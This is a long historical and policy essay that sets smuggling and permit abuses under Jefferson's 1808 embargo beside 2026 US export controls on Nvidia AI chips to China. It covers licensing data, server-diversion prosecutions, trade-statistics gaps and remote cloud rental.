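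On the same day, Jefferson wrote in his circular *To the Governors of Orleans, Georgia, S. Carolina, Massachusetts and N. Hampshire* that the earlier laws had been evaded "chiefly by vessels clearing out coastwise". He asked the governors to certify what their people needed beyond local supplies. A governor would choose a merchant he trusted and write a certificate to the collector of a port that exported flour, who could then let the shipment go. The governor also sent a duplicate to the Treasury so that officials could detect a forged signature.

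The duplicate could not show whether the flour was eaten in Massachusetts. James Sullivan, the state's governor, belonged to Jefferson's party, but many of his constituents hated the embargo, and he issued certificates freely. By mid-July the Treasury had counted certificates from him for about 50,000 barrels of flour and 100,000 bushels of corn. On 16 July Jefferson wrote to Sullivan that the food he had ordered in two months would last the state much longer than that, and asked him to stop.

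Sullivan refused. He replied that the seaport towns lived almost entirely on bread from the southern and middle states, and that if that supply stopped, there would be "mobs, riots, and convulsions" within three weeks.

Either man could have been right about the quantity. A barrel held 196 pounds of flour, so 50,000 barrels came to about 14 pounds for each of the roughly 700,000 people in Massachusetts, which then included Maine. That was enough bread for a few weeks, but people in the interior ate mostly corn and rye. For Boston alone, with about 33,000 inhabitants, the same flour came to nearly 300 pounds each, or most of a year's supply. Settling the argument would have required tracing the barrels after they landed.

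Jefferson had other reasons to be suspicious. He heard that traders near Washington were openly buying and selling Sullivan's certificates, which defeated the purpose of having a governor choose merchants he trusted. On 9 August Jefferson told Henry Dearborn, the Secretary of War, that "the Tories of Boston" were threatening insurrection over flour and that he was about to stop the shipments despite the threat. He feared that Sullivan would not stand up to the Tories.

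By then Jefferson was judging small requests himself. New York's bakers wanted flour from other states because they thought it made better bread. Jefferson told Gallatin that if they got it, people elsewhere would next ask to send ships for New York's apples. Nantucket could not grow enough grain for its people, and in November Jefferson passed a petition from the island to Levi Lincoln, the lieutenant governor of Massachusetts. Jefferson thought the islanders had smuggled so much that any shortage was their own doing, but he still asked Lincoln to make sure nobody in the state went without food.

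### The voyage of the *Beaver*

The best-known permit of 1808 went to Punqua Wingchong, a Chinese visitor who passed for a mandarin, a high official, and wanted to go home. Senator Samuel Mitchill of New York wrote to Jefferson on his behalf in July, and Jefferson decided to use the first embargo act's exception for ships under the President's direction. He told Gallatin on 25 July that the favour might make the United States better known to the Chinese government and help American merchants in China. He thought the case was so unusual that it could "lead to no embarrassment as a precedent".

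The ship, the *Beaver*, belonged to John Jacob Astor, a New York merchant who traded in furs and Chinese goods. Philadelphia merchants protested to Gallatin that Wingchong was a petty shopkeeper from Canton, but the *Beaver* sailed in August. It returned in 1809, after the embargo had ended, and by an often repeated estimate the voyage made Astor $200,000.

Jefferson could not have checked the story in time, since a letter to Canton and the reply took most of a year. He also looked mainly at the harm one ship could do to the embargo, which was slight. But the permit was valuable to Astor because his competitors' ships had to stay in port.

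### The licence policy for the H200

President Donald Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

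The H200 fits easily within the limits, with the same TPP as the H100 (15,832) and a bandwidth of 4,800. The MI325X from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit, as it had with the H20.

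An applicant has to meet several conditions.

- Supply: exports must not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- Volume: the total processing performance exported to China and Macau must be no more than 50 per cent of what customers in the United States have received of the same product.
- Users: the chips must not go to military users or to companies on the Entity List, and neither may use them remotely.
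- Customer checks: the buyer must describe its know-your-customer checks, its inquiries into who its own customers are and what they will do with the chips. The applicant must also list any intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- Testing: an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, before export.

The volume cap is looser than it may sound. It counts every unit shipped to American customers since the product went on sale, and it rises as American sales grow. If those customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. The cap ensures that the United States has more of each product than China, but it does not depend on how many chips a Chinese laboratory would need to do something dangerous.

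The testing requirement forces chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States on their way to China. This route also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff on them, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. The laboratory checks arithmetic performance, memory and connections to other chips, and it must not have a financial interest in the sale. It can catch a seller who ships a more powerful chip than the licence allows, but its tests provide no information about the buyer.

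The policy applies only to direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a dealer in Singapore wants to re-export an H200 to Shanghai, or if a Chinese company wants one for a data centre in another country. A Chinese company can therefore find it easier to get permission to use an H200 at home than abroad. Limiting the policy to direct exports keeps middlemen out of the licensed trade and gives BIS one documented shipment to follow.

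### What BIS approved and what arrived

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records that normally stay confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. It also said Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries.

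The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies and account for 31 per cent of the total. McGuire said this "calls into question" whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed national security. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

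The Pentagon's list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips. BIS applies its own definition of a military user, which depends partly on what the buyer does, and a firm the size of Tencent has a lot of civilian business. Still, the Pentagon's designation is a good reason to examine an application slowly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

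Deliveries of the H200 to China lagged behind US approvals. In May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the chip, with up to 75,000 chips on each licence, but none had arrived (The Next Web, *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*). In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries by August, after the Chinese government granted import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

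Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not admit them in bulk.

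These figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion covered all of the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales in that quarter, or the estimate is too high. It seems clear that far fewer chips had reached users in mainland China than BIS had approved. The conditions in the January rule have therefore barely been tested in practice, because the buyers they were meant to restrain have not had many of the chips for long.

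### Who decides and who checks

| Permit | Who grants it | Main evidence | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property voyage, 1808 | The President | The merchant's account of property abroad | Collectors, if the ship comes back |
| Flour certificate, 1808 | A state governor | The governor's estimate of need and trust in the merchant | Collectors certify the landing; the Treasury counts duplicates |
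| *Beaver*, 1808 | The President | A senator's introduction | Little that could affect the outcome |
| H200 licence, 2026 | BIS, with other agencies | The seller's certifications, the buyer's statements and a laboratory test | BIS, by methods it chooses |

The H200 licence requires much more evidence than any 1808 permit did, but most of the evidence about the user still comes from people who want the sale to go through. The buyer describes its own security and customer checks, and the seller passes the description on. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to confirm relevant parts of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". The rule sets no schedule for inspecting the chips in China, where American officials cannot enter a data centre at will.

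It also matters whom a mistake hurts. Sullivan would face angry voters in Boston if he refused a certificate, but if the flour went to Jamaica, that damaged Jefferson's policy, so Sullivan had every reason to be generous. Kessler, by contrast, answers for the controls themselves, but he also works for a president who had publicly promised the sales. In both cases it would help to have someone outside the approval process count what had been approved and ask where it went. The Treasury did this for Sullivan's certificates within about ten weeks. The public did not see the H200 records until a congressional committee released them, almost six months after the period they covered.

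### Reasons to grant exemptions

Exemptions can also make a strict rule workable. Without the certificates, collectors who followed Jefferson's instructions would have had to stop flour that people in Charleston or Boston needed, or let all of it through, including what smugglers carried. Food shortages would also have strengthened the embargo's opponents. An official who treats every claim of need as a fraud will eventually refuse an honest one, as the Nantucket petition illustrates.

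The H200 is not a necessity like food, so the case for selling it rests on the benefits to the United States. Technopolis News reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Sales bring American companies money for research, and Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to help a Chinese rival improve its own. Licensed buyers must also identify their remote users and risk losing future purchases if they break the rules, whereas BIS may learn nothing about a smuggler's customers. A lawful supply should also reduce what people will pay for smuggled chips.

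However, the chips are useful to the developers the controls are meant to hold back. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes the H200 as more than six times as powerful as the H20 and says it could help Chinese developers stay competitive. The threat of ending sales also weakens with each delivery. BIS would keep more influence if it licensed small batches and approved the next one only after checking how the buyer had used the last. Even then, its influence would depend on Chinese companies being free to keep buying, and in 2026 their own government was holding most of the chips at the border.

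## Middlemen, neighbouring territory and re-export

Few traders in 1808 had a permit for a foreign voyage, and most people who want restricted chips in China cannot get a licence. Many in both groups have used a route with two legs. The goods first travel openly to a place within easy reach of the barred buyer. There they get a new owner or new papers, and someone else takes them the rest of the way. An official who checks only the first leg will usually find nothing wrong.

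American merchants already knew the method from re-exporting French West Indian produce. In 1808 they did much the same with American flour, which was treated as British once a boat had carried it across a bay in Maine.

### Flour at Passamaquoddy Bay

Passamaquoddy Bay separates Maine from New Brunswick, then a British colony. Eastport, the main American town, stood on an island two or three miles from several British islands. Fog often covered the water, and people on the two sides had traded for years, legally or not.

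A merchant in Baltimore or New York could send flour to Eastport as an ordinary coasting voyage, and the collector there could truthfully certify that it had landed in the United States. Smith (2003), in *The Rogues of 'Quoddy*, a history of smuggling on Passamaquoddy Bay, reports that 19,000 barrels of flour and 2,700 barrels of pork and beef arrived in one week in early May 1808. Many of the ships had presumably sailed before their captains heard that the April act restricted voyages to border ports.

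Local accounts put the flour for the whole year at 150,000 barrels or more. New Brunswick had perhaps 35,000 people, so that would have been over 800 pounds per person. If the accounts are roughly right, most of the flour must have gone on to other British colonies.

Eastport had few warehouses, and merchants stacked barrels of flour on the beaches above the tide line. At night or in fog, boatmen took them across to Indian Island or Campobello in New Brunswick. A British merchant could then send the flour to the West Indies in a British ship. The price of the flour rose at each stage.

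| Place | Price of a barrel of flour |
|---|---|
| New York, average for 1800 to 1807 | $9.44 |
| Eastport, 1808 | $6.50 |
| Indian Island, 1808 | $12.50 |
| Jamaica, 1808 | $25 |
| St Thomas, 1808 | up to $40 |

The New York average comes from the article *Boom in Maine Wheat*, and Smith gives the prices for Eastport, Indian Island and St Thomas. Flour was cheap at Eastport because merchants had far more than the town could eat and no legal way to export it. The short trip to Indian Island nearly doubled its price.

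The sloop *Industry*, from New Brunswick, left Eastport on 18 March 1808, supposedly for Halifax in Nova Scotia. But its captain, David Way, stayed just outside American waters for ten days and took on flour from small boats while customs officers watched. On 28 March he strayed into American waters, and Lewis Delesdernier, the collector at Eastport, seized the sloop. Delesdernier could not arrest Way, because the law let him detain only the vessel and its cargo.

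Even this case was hard to prove. The owner of the warehouse that had held the flour testified that he had seen no boats go out to the *Industry* from the American shore. Another witness testified that he had helped with the smuggling, and the defence attacked his credibility.

### How Britain encouraged the trade

British officials helped the smugglers a great deal. The governments of New Brunswick and Nova Scotia allowed imports of American provisions and naval stores, and let American ships in without the usual papers. A royal order of 11 April 1808 barred the Royal Navy from stopping neutral ships carrying food or timber to British colonies in the West Indies or South America, "notwithstanding such vessels may ...". The ships could also load a cargo there for the return voyage.

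In Passamaquoddy Bay, British warships anchored on the boundary line. An American patrol that chased a smuggler past them risked a clash with the Royal Navy, only a year after HMS *Leopard* had fired on USS *Chesapeake*.

The colonies had their own reasons to cooperate. American shipowners had driven them out of much of the West Indies trade, and the embargo removed these competitors. Colonial rules allowed only British ships to carry the smuggled goods onward, so shipowners in Saint John and Halifax got the business. New Brunswick's agent in London wrote in May 1808 that he applauded Jefferson "very much as an Englishman" and even more as the colony's agent.

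This help made enforcement much harder. Once a barrel was ashore on Indian Island, the smuggler no longer had to hide it. Smith repeats a local story that the British customs inspector there asked the smugglers only to leave him a path between the barrels so that he would not break his legs.

### Timber and potash on Lake Champlain

Lake Champlain lies between New York and Vermont and drains north into Canada, so timber merchants could float their goods to market. Woodsmen cut the trees in winter and tied the logs into huge rafts, which also carried other produce. *Kindred to Treason* (Seo 2024), a study of conspiracy law, reports that lumber worth $400,000 was waiting for spring when Congress banned exports by land in March 1808.

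A few months later a Vermont trader named Van Dusen sent a raft north. It covered about two acres and was worth $25,000. A customs officer seized it near the Canadian border. Van Dusen promised a man $800, about 3 per cent of the raft's value, to get it back and deliver it to Canada. The man gathered a crew of about sixty, armed with muskets, clubs and spiked poles. They took the raft while the sentinel was away, exchanged shots with federal troops on the shore and reached Canada.

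Prosecutors charged one of the crew, Frederick Hoxie, with treason. The judge told the jury that taking back a raft by force for private gain was not making war on the United States, and the jury acquitted him. Van Dusen had paid others to take the risk, much as the merchants at Eastport paid boatmen.

Smugglers also took potash, which was made from wood ash and used in soap and glass, to Canada. In August 1808, government men intercepted the *Black Snake*, a 40-foot boat with seven oars on each side, as it carried 100 barrels of potash north, according to VTDigger's *Then again Vermonters were bitterly divided over the War of 1812* (2021). Three of the government men died in the fight that followed.

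Seo cites a local historian who found that trade from the Champlain Valley to Canada rose by 70 per cent between 1807 and 1808. Strum's *Smuggling in the War of 1812* reports that some people at the time thought the flow of goods into Canada had doubled. Some of the increase was legal, since exports by land were allowed until 12 March. The embargo also drew goods to the border that would normally have left by sea. Farmers in the Hudson Valley sold grain to smugglers, who took it north from Albany by wagon, and Canadian merchants came to Albany and Buffalo to arrange purchases.

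### Cotton through Spanish Florida

In the south, Georgia bordered East Florida, a Spanish colony whose Amelia Island lay just across the mouth of the St Marys River. Planters and merchants could lawfully send cotton, rice and provisions to the small American port of St Marys. A boat could then take the goods across the river to a harbour where foreign ships were waiting.

Spain was at war with Britain when the embargo began, but in the summer of 1808 the two countries became allies against Napoleon. British ships then had less to fear in Spanish waters. Spanish officials in Florida had no duty to enforce an American law, and the trade brought business to the poor colony. Smith lists the border with Spanish Florida among those the federal government failed to control.

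Amelia Island is in one way a better comparison for today's chip trade than Eastport. Flour that crossed Passamaquoddy Bay had already reached British territory, where officials welcomed it. Cotton on Amelia Island still had to leave a third country, as a server in Malaysia does before it can reach China. The third country's government can stop the second leg if it wants to, and the country imposing the controls can try to persuade or threaten that government.

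### Ships that claimed storm damage

A captain could also sail directly to a foreign port. He would clear for another American port with flour or lumber on board, give the usual bond and then sail to the West Indies or Nova Scotia. There he would say that a storm had damaged his ship or driven it off course. He sold the cargo, claiming that it was spoiling or that he needed money for repairs. On his return he presented a sworn account of the voyage, called a protest, and asked the government to cancel the bond under the exception for dangers of the seas.

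Captains of several ships that had come to Eastport gave the excuse that gales had blown them out to sea and further storms had driven them to the West Indies, well over a thousand miles to the south. They had a reason to go there, since flour was selling for $25 a barrel in Jamaica and lumber for $75 per thousand feet.

A collector who heard such a story had little evidence to check it against. Atlantic storms did disable ships, and the only witnesses were the crew, who had often shared in the profit, and officials in a British port, who had welcomed the cargo. The collector could have learned more by comparing many voyages. Real accidents should have been as common on ships with cheap cargoes as on ships full of flour, and no more common when prices in Jamaica were high.

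### One server's route to China

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to send servers to China. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, described "a systematic scheme to divert massive quantities of servers" in the US Department of Justice's announcement. According to the prosecutors, a typical server travelled as follows.

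1. A company in Southeast Asia orders the server from Supermicro, supposedly for its own use.
2. Supermicro builds the server and sells it to that company.
3. A logistics company repackages the server in Taiwan.
4. Brokers send it on to China, while the records still place it in Southeast Asia.

Engadget's *Three people have been charged with illegally exporting NVIDIA GPUs to China* reports the repackaging and adds that the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers for Supermicro's compliance team to inspect. Until the server leaves for China, most of the paperwork looks like that of a normal sale.

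Prosecutors say that Supermicro sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to the Southeast Asian company in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Invoices can establish the sales, but to prove the $510 million figure prosecutors have to show where the servers went.

It is less certain where the servers bought with the rest of the $2.5 billion went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by an American research group, quotes the prosecutors' claim that the company could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of them did. It estimates that the $2.5 billion paid for about 80,000 chips, so at the same average price the $510 million would have bought about 16,000.

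The claim about storage resembles the arithmetic for New Brunswick's flour. A buyer that takes far more than it could use is probably passing goods on, even if each order looks normal by itself. But a company that is building a data centre has to buy servers before it can use them, so a lack of capacity is weaker evidence than a record of onward shipment.

No court had convicted any of the three men by early December 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that two of them were about to appear in court and that the third, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and prosecutors say that its staff hid the scheme from it.

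Once a server is in China, the seller can be fairly open, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States has restricted. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors offering them online, and a vendor told the *New York Times* about an order for 2,000 chips. Resale prices could be one and a half to two times what the server builder had charged. During the embargo, the price of flour rose by about the same proportion between Eastport and Indian Island.

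### Earthmade Computer and some smaller cases

The Supermicro case begins with an order from abroad, but in the next large case, prosecutors say the middleman was an American dealer. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

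Prosecutors allege that Lui and others bought GPU servers through Earthmade in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). They allegedly sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permitted users and destinations. The charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

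Prosecutors say that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. A shipping company normally moves goods that belong to others, so such large payments make it unclear who the real buyer was. In one deal, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. No jury has yet considered these accusations.

If they are true, the server builder or distributor that supplied Earthmade may have seen only a sale to a company in California, which would have looked even more ordinary than a shipment of flour to Eastport. Asking whether a foreign buyer had Chinese owners would not have helped, because the first buyer was American.

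Other cases are smaller. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against four people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China through other countries with false paperwork. In the spring of 2026 it charged two Americans and a man from Hong Kong with conspiring to buy servers from a California company and send them to China through a firm in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN, in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the would-be smugglers had "failed to clear our diligence process" and had received no chips from Nvidia.

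Failed attempts can also lead to criminal charges, so the number of indictments does not measure how many chips arrived. The evidence is firmer for a company called Hao Global. Epoch AI notes that a plea deal supports the belief that the company's 1,776 H100-class chips reached China. That is about 2 per cent of Epoch's estimate for the Supermicro case. The quantities defendants have admitted are still far smaller than those prosecutors allege.

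### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud provider in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. Its case depends on who owned the company and how many of its chips can be located. Three weeks after BIS published the October 2023 rule, and just before the headquarters test took effect, Megaspeed moved to a new Singapore owner, which made it look like a Singaporean buyer on paper.

The timing of Megaspeed's change of owner is suspicious, but it doesn't show who controlled the company afterwards. The change may have been genuine, since many companies reorganise when a rule changes. If control passed to people outside China, Megaspeed was using a loophole or following the new rule. If someone in China still controlled it and the owners hid this, the sales may have been based on false information.

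Bloomberg reporters then compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia had found at the company's sites. Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 graphics processors. Nvidia's staff catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The difference is about 50,000 processors, which cost about $1.7 billion at the average price.

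Some or all of them may have been in places that Nvidia did not inspect. Hardware can spend months in transit or in storage while a data centre waits for power and cooling. The import records and the inspections also covered different dates, and Megaspeed may have sold some machines lawfully. Epoch AI therefore sets its lower limit for Megaspeed's diversion at zero, whereas it assumes at least $1.25 billion of diversion in the Supermicro case. Megaspeed said in 2025 that it complied with American export rules.

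On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The indictment replaces the one in the Supermicro case and also names Liaw and Chang.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number at more than 1,000 servers, some of which were for Megaspeed, which is not a defendant. If each held eight chips, 1,000 servers would contain 8,000 chips, or about a sixth of the difference between the imports and Nvidia's count. Even if a jury accepts the new charges in full, they leave most of that difference unexplained.

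### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Criminal cases cover only the shipments that investigators know about. Researchers at Epoch AI also looked at customs statistics, where each shipment should appear twice, as an export in one country and an import in the other. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion exported to China.

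The difference is consistent with diversion. A Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring a restricted server and has little reason to hide it, but a trader in Malaysia who has promised that the server will stay there has a strong reason not to declare that it is leaving for China. If the whole $3.2 billion had paid for eight-chip servers at the price in the Earthmade indictment, it would have bought about 11,000 of them, with some 91,000 chips.

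However, trade figures from two countries seldom match, and there are several innocent explanations.

- Customs offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by their last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to a warehouse in Singapore and the warehouse sends it to Shanghai, China will count an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia will count an export to Singapore.
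- Goods that only pass through a port or a free-trade zone may not appear in a country's export figures at all.
- One customs office may classify a machine as a server, and the other as computer parts.
- Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values do not. This usually adds only a few per cent.

Freight costs could not explain a sixfold difference, but the first explanation could, because Malaysia has a large electronics industry and much of its trade passes through Singapore. Many servers also contain no restricted chips, so companies may sell them to China without an American licence. The gap is a reason to look more closely at this trade, but we cannot convert it directly into a number of smuggled chips.

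Comparing the value and weight of the servers in China's records would help show whether many of them are AI servers, because an eight-chip AI server is worth far more per pound than an ordinary one. Adding in Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would show how much of the gap disappears. Historians of the embargo face a similar problem. American records should show no exports to Canada after 12 March 1808, so historians have to estimate the trade from counts made on the Canadian side.

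### Licences for five countries

The second leg, from Malaysia to China, was already illegal without an American licence, but BIS had few ways to detect it. The November 2026 licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil therefore adds a check on the first leg.

The 1808 restriction on border ports followed the same reasoning. Officials could not watch every boat at night, but they could at least decide who would send flour to Eastport. The new rule would have affected the alleged routes of both Supermicro and Earthmade, because the Southeast Asian buyer would have had to appear in a licence application. The application would give BIS a name and address to check before the servers left, though it would not expose a false buyer by itself.

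The exemption for buyers with American headquarters leaves some room for abuse. It means large American cloud providers don't need a licence for every delivery to their data centres in Malaysia, and BIS can punish them at home if they break the rules. But someone can also set up a small company in California, as the Earthmade case shows, and have chips sent to its branch in Malaysia. Catching this depends largely on how carefully BIS reads the reports that sellers must file.

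In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatened governments, writing that it would be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion". The possible consequences include restrictions on imports from such a country, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status under American export rules. BIS could also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving American exports.

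Jefferson had no comparable threat to use against New Brunswick. Its trade with the United States was already illegal, and the British government wanted the smuggling to continue. Malaysia and Singapore, by contrast, sell a great deal to the United States, so they have reason to avoid a dispute with it. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about the servers' final user. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips, including chips that only pass through the country.

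It will be hard to tell when a government is tolerating evasion. A state with weak customs offices may miss shipments it wants to stop, while one that investigates thoroughly will uncover more cases and so may look worse than a neighbour that does nothing. The exemption could also cause resentment, because a Malaysian data-centre company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor next door can get without one. BIS depends on officials in Malaysia and Singapore to find out what happens on the second leg, so it would lose a lot if they stopped helping.

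### Whether the trade will move to a sixth country

The embargo gives some reason to expect it will. Officers who guarded one harbour still had a long coast to watch. Eastport was the busiest depot in Maine, but merchants also landed flour at Little River, further down the coast, from which boats could reach the British island of Grand Manan. Others used Robbinston, opposite the New Brunswick port of St Andrews.

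Chips are much easier to move than flour because they are worth far more per pound. Flour at Eastport was worth about 3 cents a pound. An eight-chip server weighs roughly 290 pounds and, at the price in the Earthmade indictment, is worth nearly $1,000 a pound. Air freight at $5 a pound would add about half of 1 per cent to its cost. A smuggler therefore does not need to ship through a country close to China, which helps to explain why Brazil is on the list with four countries in Southeast Asia.

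But a smuggler does need a plausible buyer. An order for a thousand servers from a country with few data centres and little spare electricity would attract attention. The trade is therefore most likely to move to countries with a growing data-centre industry, where a large order is normal. Taiwan, which is not one of the five countries, already appears in the Supermicro case as the place where the servers were allegedly repackaged.

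The Commerce Department can respond by adding countries to the list, which is quicker than writing a new rule, but someone first has to notice that the trade has moved. Smugglers who move need new front companies, brokers and warehouses, so moving takes time and money even if BIS is slow to respond. Each added country also subjects more honest buyers to the licence requirement. If the list grew long enough, it would begin to resemble the worldwide system in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded the same day it introduced the list.

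## Renting chips abroad instead of importing them

A Chinese company can rent a restricted chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet from Beijing, so it does not have to smuggle the chip into China. Until November 2026, American law generally allowed this, however powerful the chip was, as long as its owner had bought and imported it lawfully.

### How a company trains a model from another country

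The company signs a contract with a cloud provider, usually for a cluster (a large group of chips wired together). Its engineers copy their program and training data to the provider's machines, start the training and monitor it from their own office. When training finishes, they download the weights.

A finished model is small enough to move easily. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a single hard drive. The training data can be much larger, but people can carry that too. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives.

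TechSpot explains that a non-Chinese cloud provider in a permitted country could also buy Nvidia chips and sell Chinese customers access to them. A data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking the export rules.

Customers who rent chips may have to share capacity with others and wait for somebody else to finish the data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. Even so, the largest Chinese companies seem to have accepted these drawbacks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

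### Why American law allowed it

Export controls apply to items, which can be goods, software or technology. Someone who rents a server receives the results of calculations, while the server stays where it is. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* adds that BIS did not consider a program exported if a foreign customer used it on an American server but could not download it.

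BIS wrote the first opinion years before anyone trained a large language model. By 2023 the opinion conflicted with the chip controls, because BIS wanted to withhold the computing power itself. A company in Shanghai needed a licence to import even one H100, but it could rent ten thousand in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres.

The Carnegie Endowment argues that BIS could have acted sooner by attaching conditions to export licences for the chips, but probably didn't because it saw no imminent threat. But most sales to Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent company, so BIS would first have had to require licences for those sales. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted the rentals, but BIS never enforced it.

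Pressure to act grew after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of also using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, although renting was not an offence. They kept a separate list of countries with black markets in smuggled chips.

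In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) reports that Megaspeed, whose missing servers may have gone to China, is also suspected of renting chips to Chinese companies.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers know who pays them but do not publish figures by nationality, so no public record shows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that they rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents.

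The upper figure comes from counting the chips that anyone could have rented.

1. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to data from Epoch AI.
2. Without sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, about 16 million remain.
3. Without the chips that the leading American AI laboratories use at cloud providers, about 11 million remain.
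4. King puts the amount commercially available to rent at about 9 million.

Chinese companies cannot have rented all of it, because universities, banks and many other businesses use the same services. The lower figure adds up what journalists have reported about particular Chinese customers, so it misses unreported deals. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if those reports are accurate. That would still add more than 60 per cent to the computing power China has at home.

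Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimate that China rents about 1 million H100-equivalents, based on simulating many combinations of uncertain inputs and examining the spread of results. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, domestic chips and access to Western clouds. If both figures are right, China rents more than a third of its computing power.

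A second analyst at ChinaTalk started from the work Chinese AI companies do and estimated that it requires about 2.8 million. The close match between the two estimates is weaker support than it seems, because the analyst already knew the first result and admitted to a good deal of guessing.

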